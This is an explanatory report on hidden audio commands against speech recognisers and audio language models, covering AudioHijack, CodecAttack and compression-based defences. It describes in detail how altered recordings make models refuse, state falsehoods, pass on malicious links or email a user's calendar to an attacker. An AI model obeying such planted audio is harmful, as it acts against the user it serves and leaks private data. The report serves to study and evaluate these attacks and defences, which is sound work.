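The system also depends on the first company's diligence. Before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, was fined $6 million and faced two dozen criminal charges, as Barrington and colleagues recount. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, was fined $1 million. According to the Federal Communications Commission, Lingo had given the calls an A, although they displayed the phone number of someone uninvolved.

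## Can sounds hidden in a recording take control of an assistant?

A recording can contain a hidden command that a model responds to while a listener hears only ordinary speech or music. This differs from a cloned voice, which deceives a system about who is speaking but says words that anyone on the line can hear. The most thorough test of hidden commands on audio language models used AudioHijack, an attack that Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attack usually worked on downloadable models, and less often on versions that Microsoft and Mistral run for customers. The researchers did not try it on a finished consumer assistant.

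### Garbled speech, ultrasound and altered recordings

Researchers made the first hidden commands in 2015 and 2016 by distorting speech until people heard little more than noise, while phone assistants still recognised the words. A speech recogniser reduces sound to a rough summary of which frequencies are present from moment to moment, so an attacker can keep that summary mostly intact while damaging the detail that people rely on. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) note in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that such attacks often required detailed knowledge of one particular model. Anyone nearby would also have noticed the noise, even without understanding it.

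In 2017, researchers made spoken commands inaudible by shifting them up to ultrasonic frequencies, then played them close to a phone. A microphone's electronics slightly distort strong ultrasound, and this distortion recreates the command at ordinary speech frequencies inside the device. Assistants such as Siri treated the result as speech. This attack can't travel down a phone line or through most voice apps. Even at 24,000 samples a second, digital audio carries nothing above 12 kHz, and ultrasound lies above the limit of human hearing, which is nearly 20 kHz.

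A later attack called NUIT could reach a device through an online video, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio. The university's researchers used NUIT to control the voice interfaces of popular products.

By 2018, several groups could alter an ordinary recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as a sentence of their choosing, such as an instruction to open a malicious website. Some hid the changes where louder sounds would mask them, using the same limit of human hearing that MP3 compression relies on. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* and note that many of the attacks needed a new alteration for each recording, which made them less practical. Later researchers developed fixed sounds that worked with many recordings, at first only when precisely aligned with the recording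 and then at any point in it.

### What changed when models began to interpret sound

The 2018 attacks produced false transcripts, which could do harm only if they matched a command the assistant would carry out. Early assistants had a limited set of commands. An audio language model can answer questions about a recording, translate it or act on it, so an attacker has many more outcomes to aim for.

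Ma and colleagues tested how far a fixed sound could steer two such models, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. They placed the same short sound before many speech recordings and tried to make the models return nothing. Earlier work had silenced a mid-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with 0.64 seconds of sound. That length never silenced Qwen2-Audio, but 1.6 seconds did in 95.5% of cases and 3.2 seconds did in all of them.

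Granite-Speech was harder to silence, and the success rate depended on how the software selected words. A 3.2-second sound silenced it 98.5% of the time when it took the most likely word at each step, but 46% of the time when it compared several candidate sentences before picking one.

Ma and colleagues also made the models ignore a written instruction and perform a different task. Another version of the attack silenced a model only when the speaker was of a particular gender or used a particular language. A company might be slow to notice such an attack because its service would still work for everyone else.

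Tool calls and memory make these attacks even more dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of security risks that some assistants keep memories between sessions. One of their examples is CarMem, a memory system for in-car assistants that stores a driver's preferences. If a recording plants a false entry in such a memory, the entry can affect conversations long after the recording ends.

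According to Chen and colleagues, only one study before AudioHijack had tried to plant instructions in audio that a user supplies without knowing it has been altered. That study demonstrated the attack on two models, and listeners could hear the changes.

### How AudioHijack diverts a model

Suppose a manager asks her assistant to summarise a recording of a supplier's presentation, and the supplier has altered the file. The assistant can read her calendar and send email. The supplier can't change her request and doesn't know whether she will type or speak it, or whether she will ask for a summary, a translation or a list of speakers. If the attack works, the assistant starts looking up her appointments and emailing them to the supplier.

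A language model builds its reply piece by piece, calculating which piece is most likely to come next. The alterations to the recording shift these probabilities until the most likely reply is the one the attacker chose, so the file doesn't need to contain a whispered command. Each piece also depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins by agreeing to send an email tends to lead to the tool call. Because the attack works on the reply, it can succeed even with models that were never able to follow spoken instructions.

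Attackers have difficulty making one recording work with requests they have never seen. For each piece of its reply, the model gives every earlier part of the input a weight, called attention, that sets how much it contributes. The weights add up to one, so more attention to the recording leaves less for the user's request and everything else. Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks drew attention to the recording, but when an attack failed on a new request, attention shifted to the user's words. They therefore designed the alterations to attract attention and prepared each recording using many different requests.

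Both steps helped. On Voxtral Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, recordings prepared for a single request succeeded with other requests in 18 to 65% of cases, depending on the goal. Recordings prepared for many requests succeeded in more than 77%.

AudioHijack alters a recording in a way that resembles room echo, instead of laying a separate noise over it. In any room, a microphone picks up a voice directly and then again, more faintly, as the sound bounces off the walls. Listeners are used to this echo and tend to ignore it.

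To measure how well the echo method hides its changes to speech, Chen and colleagues used the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the original sound divided by the power of the change. The echo method scored 29.3 dB, so the change had about one 850th of the power of the speech. The better of two methods that add noise directly scored 22.2 dB, or about one 160th. Software that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality gave the echo method 3.16 and the noise method 2.23, on a scale that ends at about 4.5.

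However, the comparison used a version of the recording that already had natural echo added, so the echo didn't count as a change. Someone who knew the original might notice that it now seemed to come from a different room. Chen and colleagues relied on these software measures and did not report a listening test with people. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* calls the sounds "completely undetectable to the human ear", which overstates the evidence, because a faint echo is audible even if it doesn't sound suspicious.

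### Results on models the researchers could download

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 audio language models, trying to make them misbehave in six ways: claim that they couldn't hear the recording, refuse an ordinary request, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, adopt a strange persona or misuse a tool. They prepared each recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others, some typed and some spoken. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

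Both ends of that range come from tool misuse, which the researchers could test on only three models because the other ten didn't support tools. The other five kinds averaged between 84 and 94% across all 13 models. Those averages cover 13,000 trials but appear to involve only about 130 altered recordings, each tested with 100 requests. They are therefore better evidence that the attack works with many requests than that it works with any recording.

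One model, SpeechGPT, resisted the attack, which had success rates of 15 to 42% on it. Its table of sound tokens has only 1,000 entries, so most small changes to the audio don't change the tokens. Other models that use tokens have tables with more than 16,300 entries, and the attack worked on them about as well as on models with continuous features. Rounding sounds to the nearest token therefore gives some protection when the table is very small, but a table that small also loses detail the model needs to understand speech.

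For the tool tests, Chen and colleagues gave the three models tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool, in valid form and with the attacker's details. Where the table gives a range, they tried two forms of the attacker's chosen reply.

| What the attacker wanted | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
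|---|---|---|---|
| A web search | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| A file download | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Calendar entries sent by email | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The calendar attack is the most worrying because it sends private information to a stranger. It is also where Voxtral Mini did best. It made the tool calls in only 63% of trials, largely because it often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. Of those calls, 97% were in valid form, and 96% of the valid ones had the right details:

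0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59.

Asking the user to confirm an action aloud works better against AudioHijack than against a malicious caller, because AudioHijack's attacker controls only the recording and the real user can say no. Confirmation is still a poor safeguard if it depends on a model that sometimes skips it.

### Results on models run by Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then prepared altered recordings on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, and sent the recordings to three models that companies can rent, one on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and two from Mistral.

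| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral Mini at Mistral | Voxtral Small at Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues selected 50 trials of each kind that had already succeeded on their own copies. A real attacker could also discard recordings that failed at home, but could not choose which request the user would make. On the researchers' copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, tool misuse succeeded about 85% of the time. If the failures there would also have failed on Azure, the rate without selection would be about half:

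0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49.

With so few trials, the gap between 58% and 65% could easily be due to chance. But even a 50% success rate is high for an attack that makes an assistant act against its user.

It is unclear why the attacks succeeded less often on the first two services, since the researchers had copies of nominally the same models. They didn't know exactly how each service describes tools to its model, which could explain why some attempts to trigger tool misuse failed. That explains the drop in falsehoods and malicious links less well.

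Chen and colleagues call these services commercial voice agents, but they tested them through programming interfaces, with tools they defined themselves. A finished assistant might limit which addresses it can email, show the user a draft before sending it, or block unfamiliar downloads. It might also have more powerful tools. The tests show that the models can request harmful actions, but not how often a product built on them would carry those actions out.

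Microsoft made a similar point in a statement published in IEEE Spectrum and reproduced by Futurism. It welcomed the research but said the experiment involved "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas customers normally use models inside applications. It said it offers developers tools and guidance to add further protection. Microsoft's description of the experiment is fair, but its approach leaves the protection to each developer. Mistral did not respond to the magazine. Chen and colleagues say they had reported the weakness to both companies and supplied examples.

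### What the attack needs

The main obstacle for an attacker is the need for white-box access. AudioHijack requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one, because the attacker has to calculate how each small change in the sound affects the reply. OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live, and Chen and colleagues did not attack either assistant. A company that rents an open model is more exposed, because anyone can download the same model and use it to prepare an attack, even if the supplier keeps its servers secure.

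The attack transferred less well to a different model. Voxtral Small has a language model with 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), against 3 billion for Voxtral Mini, though both process sound with the same encoder. Recordings prepared on the small model caused tool misuse in 41% of trials on the large one. The success rate for malicious links fell to 14%, probably because a link only works if the model reproduces it exactly. The shared encoder may explain much of the remaining success, so a model with a different encoder would be a harder target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't transfer well enough between models, especially those from different families.

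The length of the recording also matters. In one test, the researchers altered only 15 seconds of a longer clip to try to make Gemma-3n, Google's small model for phones and the smallest of the 13, respond that it couldn't hear the audio. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with a one-minute clip, 76% at five minutes and 58% at ten. The altered part made up a quarter of the shortest clip but only 2.5% of the longest, so it competed with far more sound for the model's attention. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%.

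An attacker who controls a whole podcast could therefore alter more of the audio than a guest who speaks briefly in an hour-long meeting. But the test covered one model and one of the simpler goals. Tool misuse requires a more exact reply, and its success rate may fall faster. Chen and colleagues did not test clips longer than ten minutes because their hardware ran out of memory.

Very short recordings are difficult to use in an attack because they leave little sound to alter. On Voxtral Mini, attacks using a ten-second clip succeeded at least 75% of the time for every kind of misbehaviour, but with a 7.5-second clip the lowest success rate was 63%. Making the model's choice of words more random reduced the success rate of tool misuse more than that of the other attacks, because one wrong symbol can invalidate a tool call.

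An attacker who has the model can prepare a recording quickly. Futurism reports that Meng Chen, the lead author, put the preparation time at half an hour. The ten-minute clips took less than two hours to prepare. The attacker can then reuse the recording against anyone who gives it to the same model, so even a modest success rate could affect many people if the recording is popular.

Futurism opens with a scenario in which a video playing in the background hijacks a nearby phone or smart speaker, which then exposes the owner's photos and bank accounts. This goes beyond the experiments. Chen and colleagues sent audio files straight to the models. They did not test any phone or smart speaker, or play the files through a loudspeaker, which would have mixed real echo and background noise with the artificial echo.

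They also didn't test whether the commands still worked after the altered recordings were compressed with MP3, Opus or any other codec. They did resample, filter and coarsen recordings, and apply linear prediction, a technique that many speech codecs use, but only to look for signs of an attack. They didn't report how often the attack succeeded after these distortions. A file that works when an attacker sends it directly to a model might fail after a messaging app has compressed it.

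## Why was compression thought to remove hidden commands?

An MP3 encoder saves space by dropping sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice. An attacker who hides a command in a recording tries to change only those sounds. Compressing the recording should therefore remove the command and keep the speech. Most voice agents receive compressed audio anyway, so this protection would require no extra step.

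The idea came from research on attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) kept their changes to the audio below the calculated limit of human hearing, and suggested that MP3 might remove exactly those inaudible parts. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), a paper on audio puzzles for telling people from bots, cites several studies that proposed MP3 as a countermeasure.

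However, the overlap was never complete. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a hidden command has to use the frequencies on which the recogniser was trained. Those frequencies carry speech, so a codec can't simply drop them. The changes were also partly audible, which makes a codec less likely to discard them. None of 22 listeners could make out the hidden words, but when another group compared altered recordings directly with the originals, they usually rated the originals higher.

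### MP3 against attacks on speech recognisers

Early results seemed to show that compression removed hidden commands. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) altered 100 recordings in five ways each to make Mozilla's speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, produce a sentence they had chosen. The attack success rate was about 92% before compression and zero after compression with MP3 or AMR, the mobile-phone codec.

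Compression only partly restored the original words. DeepSpeech made about 37 errors per hundred words on the untouched recordings, compared with 78 on the altered ones after MP3 compression and 67 after AMR compression. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the attacker's chosen sentence exactly, so compression could defeat it by changing a single word. That is enough to stop a fraudulent transfer, but the system may also fail to recognise the user's own request.

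*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested MP3 against a simpler attack, designed to cause transcription errors of any kind. The speech recogniser, ESPnet, got 17.8% of characters wrong on ordinary recordings. The attack changed the numbers that ESPnet computes from sound, which raised the error rate to 70.5%. Turning those numbers back into sound weakened the attack, and the rate fell to 62.2%. Compressing that sound as a 24 kbps MP3 lowered it to 57.4%.

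The paper reports a reduction of about a fifth, but this combines the last two steps. MP3 by itself removed only about a ninth of the errors that the rebuilt attack had added:

(62.2 − 57.4) ÷ (62.2 − 17.8) = 0.11.

This may understate how much of the alteration MP3 removed, because compression at 24 kbps causes its own errors. On speech with faint white noise, MP3 raised the error rate from 19.1 to 29.1. Andronic and colleagues found that MP3 worsened transcripts with every kind of ordinary noise they tried, and they take the contrast as evidence that it acts specifically on attacks.

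A more serious problem is that the alterations were noticeable. In most of the attacked recordings, they were more powerful than the speech. The researchers deliberately chose a simple attack, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about changes people can't hear, which is where the argument for MP3 should work best.

Later summaries have overstated these results. Roh and colleagues, whose own attack is designed to survive codecs, write that the experiment showed MP3 compression removing alterations aimed at DeepSpeech. But the experiment used the ESPnet recogniser, and most of the added errors remained after compression.

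### Detecting an attack by distorting the sound

Software can also detect a hidden command by its fragility, without needing to recover the original words. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) distorts a recording slightly, transcribes it before and after, and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same transcript both times. In one example, the recogniser transcribed an altered clip as "hey google", but after four of the five distortions tested, it transcribed the clip as "this is no place for you", the sentence in the original recording.

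Three of the five were simple operations. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact summary, as codecs do, though none of the five was MP3 or Opus. One summary, a Mel spectrogram, records how much energy each band of frequencies contains, with the bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. The other uses linear prediction, which models the human vocal tract.

The researchers first tested WaveGuard on four existing attacks that were not designed to evade it. They then built their own attacks with full knowledge of the defence, looking for alterations that would give the same false transcript before and after the distortion. The table shows how often WaveGuard classified recordings correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

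| Distortion | Four existing attacks | Attack prepared for WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 88–100% | 50% |
| Rounding samples more coarsely | 88–99% | 50% |
| Turning down the lowest and highest frequencies | 86–100% | 50% |
| Rebuilding from a Mel spectrogram | 92–100% | 95.5% |
| Rebuilding from linear prediction | 83–100% | 86% |

The three simple distortions became useless once the attacker knew about them. The two rebuilding methods remained much more effective, but their scores should be read with some caution because the alterations prepared against them produced the chosen sentence in only 34 to 43% of cases even before the distortion, and never after it.

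Hussain and colleagues then allowed louder alterations, and both methods eventually fell to 50% as well. By then the alterations were only about 15 to 17 dB quieter than the speech, whereas alterations 33 to 44 dB quieter had defeated the simple distortions. For comparison, the background noise in a quiet room is about 31 dB quieter than a person talking.

This supports a weaker version of the original argument. Rebuilding speech from a compact summary may not stop a prepared attacker, but it can force the attacker to make changes that people would hear. That protects someone who plays an altered podcast to their assistant, but does much less for a bank whose voice agent answers calls when no staff are listening.

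*Dompteur* (2021) tested the argument more directly, with a recogniser that first deletes the parts of the sound that people can't hear. Attacks designed with knowledge of this filter still worked, so they must have relied on sound that a listener could in principle hear.

### EnCodec against an audio language model

The main evidence on audio language models comes from Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They used bursts of noise two or four seconds long to try to make Qwen2-Audio output one of three phrases: "Hey Qwen", or the same greeting followed by a request to delete calendar events or to send money. The noise was the only sound the model received, so they did not test changes hidden in someone's speech. When they gave the model the noise as a file, it produced the chosen phrase in all ten responses for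 each version of the noise. They checked only the text, and no calendar or bank account was connected.

The researchers also tested the attack through the air by playing the noise on a Chromebook laptop, recording it with an iPhone 15, and giving the recording to the model. Noise prepared only for direct delivery never worked. After they prepared the noise to withstand simulated distortions, all ten responses contained the phrase. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference.

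Next they tested the noise against defences they had not allowed for when preparing it, including EnCodec, the neural codec, at five bitrates. The table gives the attack success rate for "Hey Qwen", with the noise either sent directly as a file or played and re-recorded.

| Noise | 1.5 kbps | 3 kbps | 6 kbps | 12 kbps | 24 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
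| Re-recorded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sadasivan and colleagues call EnCodec the most effective defence they tried. However, the table is limited evidence for a general conclusion because it covers noise made for a single phrase. If each figure is based on ten responses, as in their other tests, the 50% means that five contained the phrase. The attack's one partial success came at the highest bitrate, where EnCodec preserves the most detail, so the protection appears to depend on heavy compression.

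The zeros for re-recorded noise aren't strong evidence for EnCodec in particular, because changing the sampling rate by 20% also stopped the re-recorded noise completely. Noise sent directly still worked every time after the same change, so playing it through the air had apparently made the attack more fragile. However, the re-recorded noise still worked every time after moderate noise reduction.

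The researchers warn that an attacker who knew about such defences could prepare for them, and one of their results suggests this is possible. When they shifted the noise slightly in time, it kept working only if it had been prepared with such shifts in mind. They did not test whether noise could be prepared for EnCodec in the same way.

### How the result depends on the codec and the attack

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared ordinary and neural codecs at similar bitrates. They attacked two speech recognisers, a small version of Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0, using 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud. The attacks aimed only to cause errors. Random noise of the same size barely affected either recogniser, so the errors came from the design of the changes to the audio, not their loudness.

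The main comparison used attacks prepared without any codec in mind. The figures are errors per hundred words.

| Condition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| Attack, then MP3 at 8 kbps | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Attack, then Opus at 4.5 kbps | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Attack, then EnCodec at 4.5 kbps | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Attack, then DAC at 4.5 kbps | 11.1 | 6.3 |
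| Attack, then Mimi at 4.4 kbps | 8.9 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs removed most of the attack's effect. MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's errors but made wav2vec 2.0 less accurate than it was with no codec. The attack had affected wav2vec 2.0 relatively little, so there was less to repair, and MP3 and Opus themselves distort speech badly at such low bitrates.

The number of learned tables a neural codec used to round the sound also affected the results. An intermediate number usually gave the fewest errors. With very few tables the codec lost some of the speech, and with many it also preserved the attack.

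Prescott and colleagues then prepared two attacks that took the codec into account. The first used a crude approximation of the codec's rounding, and the neural codecs still seemed to work very well against it. With EnCodec, Whisper made only 7.1 errors per hundred words, compared with 10.5 under the earlier attack that ignored the codec, even though the new attack could make changes five times as large. An attacker who knows more and can make larger changes should do at least as well, so the low figure probably reflects a badly prepared attack. Measurements of the attack's progress support this explanation.

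The second attack, which approximated the rounding more closely, caused substantially more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of tables, and the middle setting lost most of its advantage. The researchers did not tune this attack for each codec, so it isn't the worst case. A company that relied on the first two experiments could have chosen a poor codec setting. Like the MP3 experiment on ESPnet, this one did not test whether an attacker could still make the system transcribe a particular sentence, which is harder than causing errors.

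### Attackers who know about the codec

Most of the evidence that compression removes hidden commands comes from attacks designed without compression in mind. An attack prepared on uncompressed sound uses whatever changes affect the model most easily, including many that a codec would delete. Its failure after compression shows that those changes were fragile, but other changes to the same recording might survive.

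Researchers knew about this gap from the start. Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the attack that Das and colleagues used. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, they report that trivial modifications to the audio could break their ordinary alterations. They also made alterations for DeepSpeech that survived MP3 compression, but these had to be about 15 dB louder (more than five times the amplitude), and the paper gives no success rate for them. Roh and colleagues overlook this result when they say that no earlier attack had withstood compression.

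Das and colleagues state that they assumed the attacker had not prepared for the defence, because they found a prepared attack too slow and unreliable. That was a reasonable limit for a demonstration, but computing costs fall and methods improve. In image recognition, several defences compressed or otherwise transformed pictures before classifying them, and attackers had already got past these by taking the transformation into account. Hussain and colleagues also cite an audio detector that compared the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole, but later researchers fooled it every time.

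How well an attacker can prepare also depends on why the audio is compressed. Messaging apps and phone companies compress speech to save bandwidth while keeping it pleasant to listen to, so they have no reason to choose the setting that most disrupts an attack. Their usual bitrates are well above the 4 to 8 kbps that Prescott and colleagues tested. Anyone can use the same app, so an attacker can test its effect on a recording before sending one to a victim. A file that a user uploads directly may not go through this compression.

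A company that adds compression as a defence can apply the codec to every recording, including direct uploads, and choose a lower bitrate than the network uses. It can also compare the model's output with and without the codec, as WaveGuard does with its distortions, or vary the settings so that an attacker can't be sure which ones to prepare for. But heavier compression also causes more transcription errors for honest users. In the test by Das and colleagues, AMR raised DeepSpeech's errors on unattacked recordings from about 37 to 49 per hundred words.

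## How can a hidden command survive compression?

The experiments that suggested compression was a defence mostly used attacks prepared on uncompressed sound. In May 2026, Roh and colleagues published CodecAttack, which is designed for compression and changes the part of the sound that codecs keep. In their main test, they compressed altered recordings of banking requests with Opus at 64 kbps or more, then gave them to Qwen2-Audio. The model produced the attacker's chosen words in 80 to 88% of cases.

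This is strong evidence against relying on ordinary compression to remove a hidden command. The paper's explanation of why the attack survives is less convincing, and several of its figures don't fit that explanation.

### Changing what the codec keeps

Earlier attacks changed individual samples of a recording, and compression removed many of the changes. CodecAttack instead changes the recording's latent representation, which is the set of numbers that EnCodec's encoder produces from the sound. EnCodec's decoder then turns the altered numbers back into an ordinary audio file.

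The decoder was trained to rebuild speech and music from a compact set of numbers, so those numbers mostly describe features that listeners notice. Changing the numbers changes those features. Opus and MP3 are also designed to preserve what listeners notice, so the change should survive compression along with the speech, while fainter sounds added to the recording may be lost.

Another group had avoided the problem by altering numbers inside the model's encoder, after any compression, but an attacker needs control of the running system to do this. With CodecAttack, the attacker needs a copy of the model to prepare the recording, and then only has to send it.

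Roh and colleagues don't report whether CodecAttack survives EnCodec itself, which would be the most direct test of the principle. They say that the attack survives both neural and traditional codecs, but they give results only for Opus, MP3 and AAC. EnCodec stopped the noise attack on Qwen2-Audio at 12 kbps and below. It normally rounds its latent numbers to the nearest entries in its tables before sending them, a step that CodecAttack skips.

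### The comparison on banking recordings

For the main test, Roh and colleagues paired 50 recordings of routine English banking requests with 50 sentences for the model to output, about matters such as disclosing a PIN, confirming a transfer or lifting a fraud warning. An attempt succeeded only if the model's reply contained the whole sentence, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. The test did not measure whether any money would have moved.

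The researchers compared CodecAttack with an attack that changed the waveform directly. They prepared both attacks for Opus compression in the same way, and neither for MP3 or AAC. Both had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, so the change had roughly a quarter of the power of the speech. If anything, using the same ratio favoured the waveform attack, because part of the change in CodecAttack's recordings is the error EnCodec makes when it rebuilds any sound.

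| Compression | Latent attack (CodecAttack) | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 24 kbps | 44% | 18% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 96 kbps | 86% | 22% |
| Opus, 128 or 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 8% | 10% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 192 kbps | 90% | 22% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbps | 2% | 0% |

The gap at 64 kbps and above is far too large to be chance. At 128 kbps, for example, it is 44 successes out of 50 against 13. The number of recordings is uncertain. The main text describes 50, but the appendix lists 25 clips and describes five kinds of command with five phrasings each, which also makes 25. If each clip appeared twice, the 50 trials are less independent than they seem.

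A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report how often the waveform attack succeeded before compression. Its success rate stays between 22 and 26% from 64 to 192 kbps, although Opus discards less and less of the sound over that range. The waveform attack may therefore have worked only about a quarter of the time to begin with. CodecAttack's rate without compression was 88%. On that assumption, Opus at 24 kbps left CodecAttack with half of its successes and the waveform attack with more than two thirds:

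44 ÷ 88 = 0.50, and 18 ÷ 26 = 0.69.

Testing the waveform attack on uncompressed files would show whether Roh and colleagues are right that CodecAttack is better at surviving compression. If the waveform attack works far more often on those files than on compressed ones, they are right. If not, the comparison shows only that CodecAttack is much better at controlling the model.

Another of their experiments contradicts their claim that robustness comes from where the attacker makes the changes and not from preparing the attack for compression. They made a version of CodecAttack for music clips that still changed the latent representation but was not prepared for compression. It succeeded every time on uncompressed files but never after Opus at 32 kbps or below, where the prepared version succeeded in up to 60% of cases. After AAC at 64 kbps, the unprepared version succeeded in 15% of cases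 and the prepared one in 47.5%.

### Where the changes lie in the spectrum

Roh and colleagues attribute CodecAttack's survival to the frequencies it uses. They found 88.4% of the latent alteration's energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform alteration. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved the two about equally well. On a similarity scale where 1 means an alteration kept its shape, both scored about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz after Opus compression at 16 kbps.

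Much of this concentration comes from EnCodec's decoder. When the researchers changed the latent numbers at random, 92 to 93% of the resulting energy fell below 4 kHz. The attack put 42% of its energy below 400 Hz, compared with about 21% for random changes. It also put 11.6% above 4 kHz, more than the random changes did, so Roh and colleagues overstate the limit when they conclude that the decoder can't direct changes into the high frequencies at all.

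The difference between 88.4% and 70.1% also seems too small to explain the results. If a codec removed everything above 4 kHz, the latent alteration would lose about 0.5 dB and the waveform alteration about 1.5 dB, so most of both would remain. Opus does not remove those frequencies at 64 kbps and above, where the gap between the attacks is widest. The explanation works better at low bitrates, where CodecAttack is also weak.

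Even a modest loss could matter if an attack depends on all its parts. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a different waveform attack, which makes Qwen2-Audio answer harmful requests. Removing the highest of eight frequency bands from the alteration cut the success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%. But each band's importance closely tracked its share of the alteration's energy. When the researchers redrew the bands to have equal width or equal energy, removing any of the eight could sharply reduce success. An attack's energy can therefore be concentrated in one frequency region without the model being especially vulnerable there.

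This supports the idea that losing the highest frequencies could ruin a waveform attack, but it doesn't show that CodecAttack succeeds because it avoids them. Roh and colleagues could have tested this by confining the waveform attack to frequencies below 4 kHz, but they don't report doing so.

The frequency of a change is also a poor guide to whether it will affect a model. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) altered speech to disrupt how several models encode it. With one model, HuBERT, the alteration produced about 193 errors per hundred words (the total can exceed 100 because inserted words count as errors). When the researchers shifted the same alteration in time relative to the speech, it produced only about 14, although its frequencies and energy were unchanged. The right frequencies may help an alteration get through a codec, but its effect on the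 model depends on how it lines up in time with the speech.

### Results by task, model and codec

Roh and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, preparing separate recordings for each model. In a simulated job interview, the attacker wanted the model to strongly recommend underqualified candidates described in 25 English and 24 Mandarin clips. In the music tests, the attacker wanted it to label 40 clips as human-made and to report no copyright match for 45 others. The table gives attack success rates at the paper's main setting for how much the attack alters the audio.

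| Task | Model | Uncompressed | Opus 16 kbps | Opus 64 kbps | Opus 128 kbps | MP3 128 kbps | AAC 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Qwen2-Audio | 88% | 10% | 80% | 88% | 88% | 2% |
| Bank | Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 36% | 76% | 82% | 82% | 66% |
| Bank | Audio Flamingo 3 | 44% | 2% | 40% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| Interview, English | Qwen2-Audio | 92% | 4% | 88% | 88% | 92% | 8% |
| Interview, English | Qwen2.5-Omni | 84% | 48% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
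| Interview, English | Audio Flamingo 3 | 36% | 0% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| Interview, Mandarin | Qwen2-Audio | 29.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 20.8% |
| Interview, Mandarin | Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.8% | 4.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Interview, Mandarin | Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.8% | 0% | 16.7% | 25% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Music, AI check | Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
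| Music, AI check | Qwen2.5-Omni | 95% | 22.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 85% | 65% |
| Music, AI check | Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 97.5% | 95% | 65% |
| Music, copyright | Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 53.3% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Music, copyright | Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 28.9% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Music, copyright | Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 20% | 95.6% | 100% | 97.8% | 77.8% |

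At 128 kbps, Opus and MP3 barely reduced the success rate for any model or task. Nearly all the attacks that failed at that bitrate had also failed before compression. This was clearest in the Mandarin interviews, where the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni worked with 5 of the 24 uncompressed clips and with the same number after most kinds of compression. Roh and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when the recording is in the same language as the model's instructions, which were in English.

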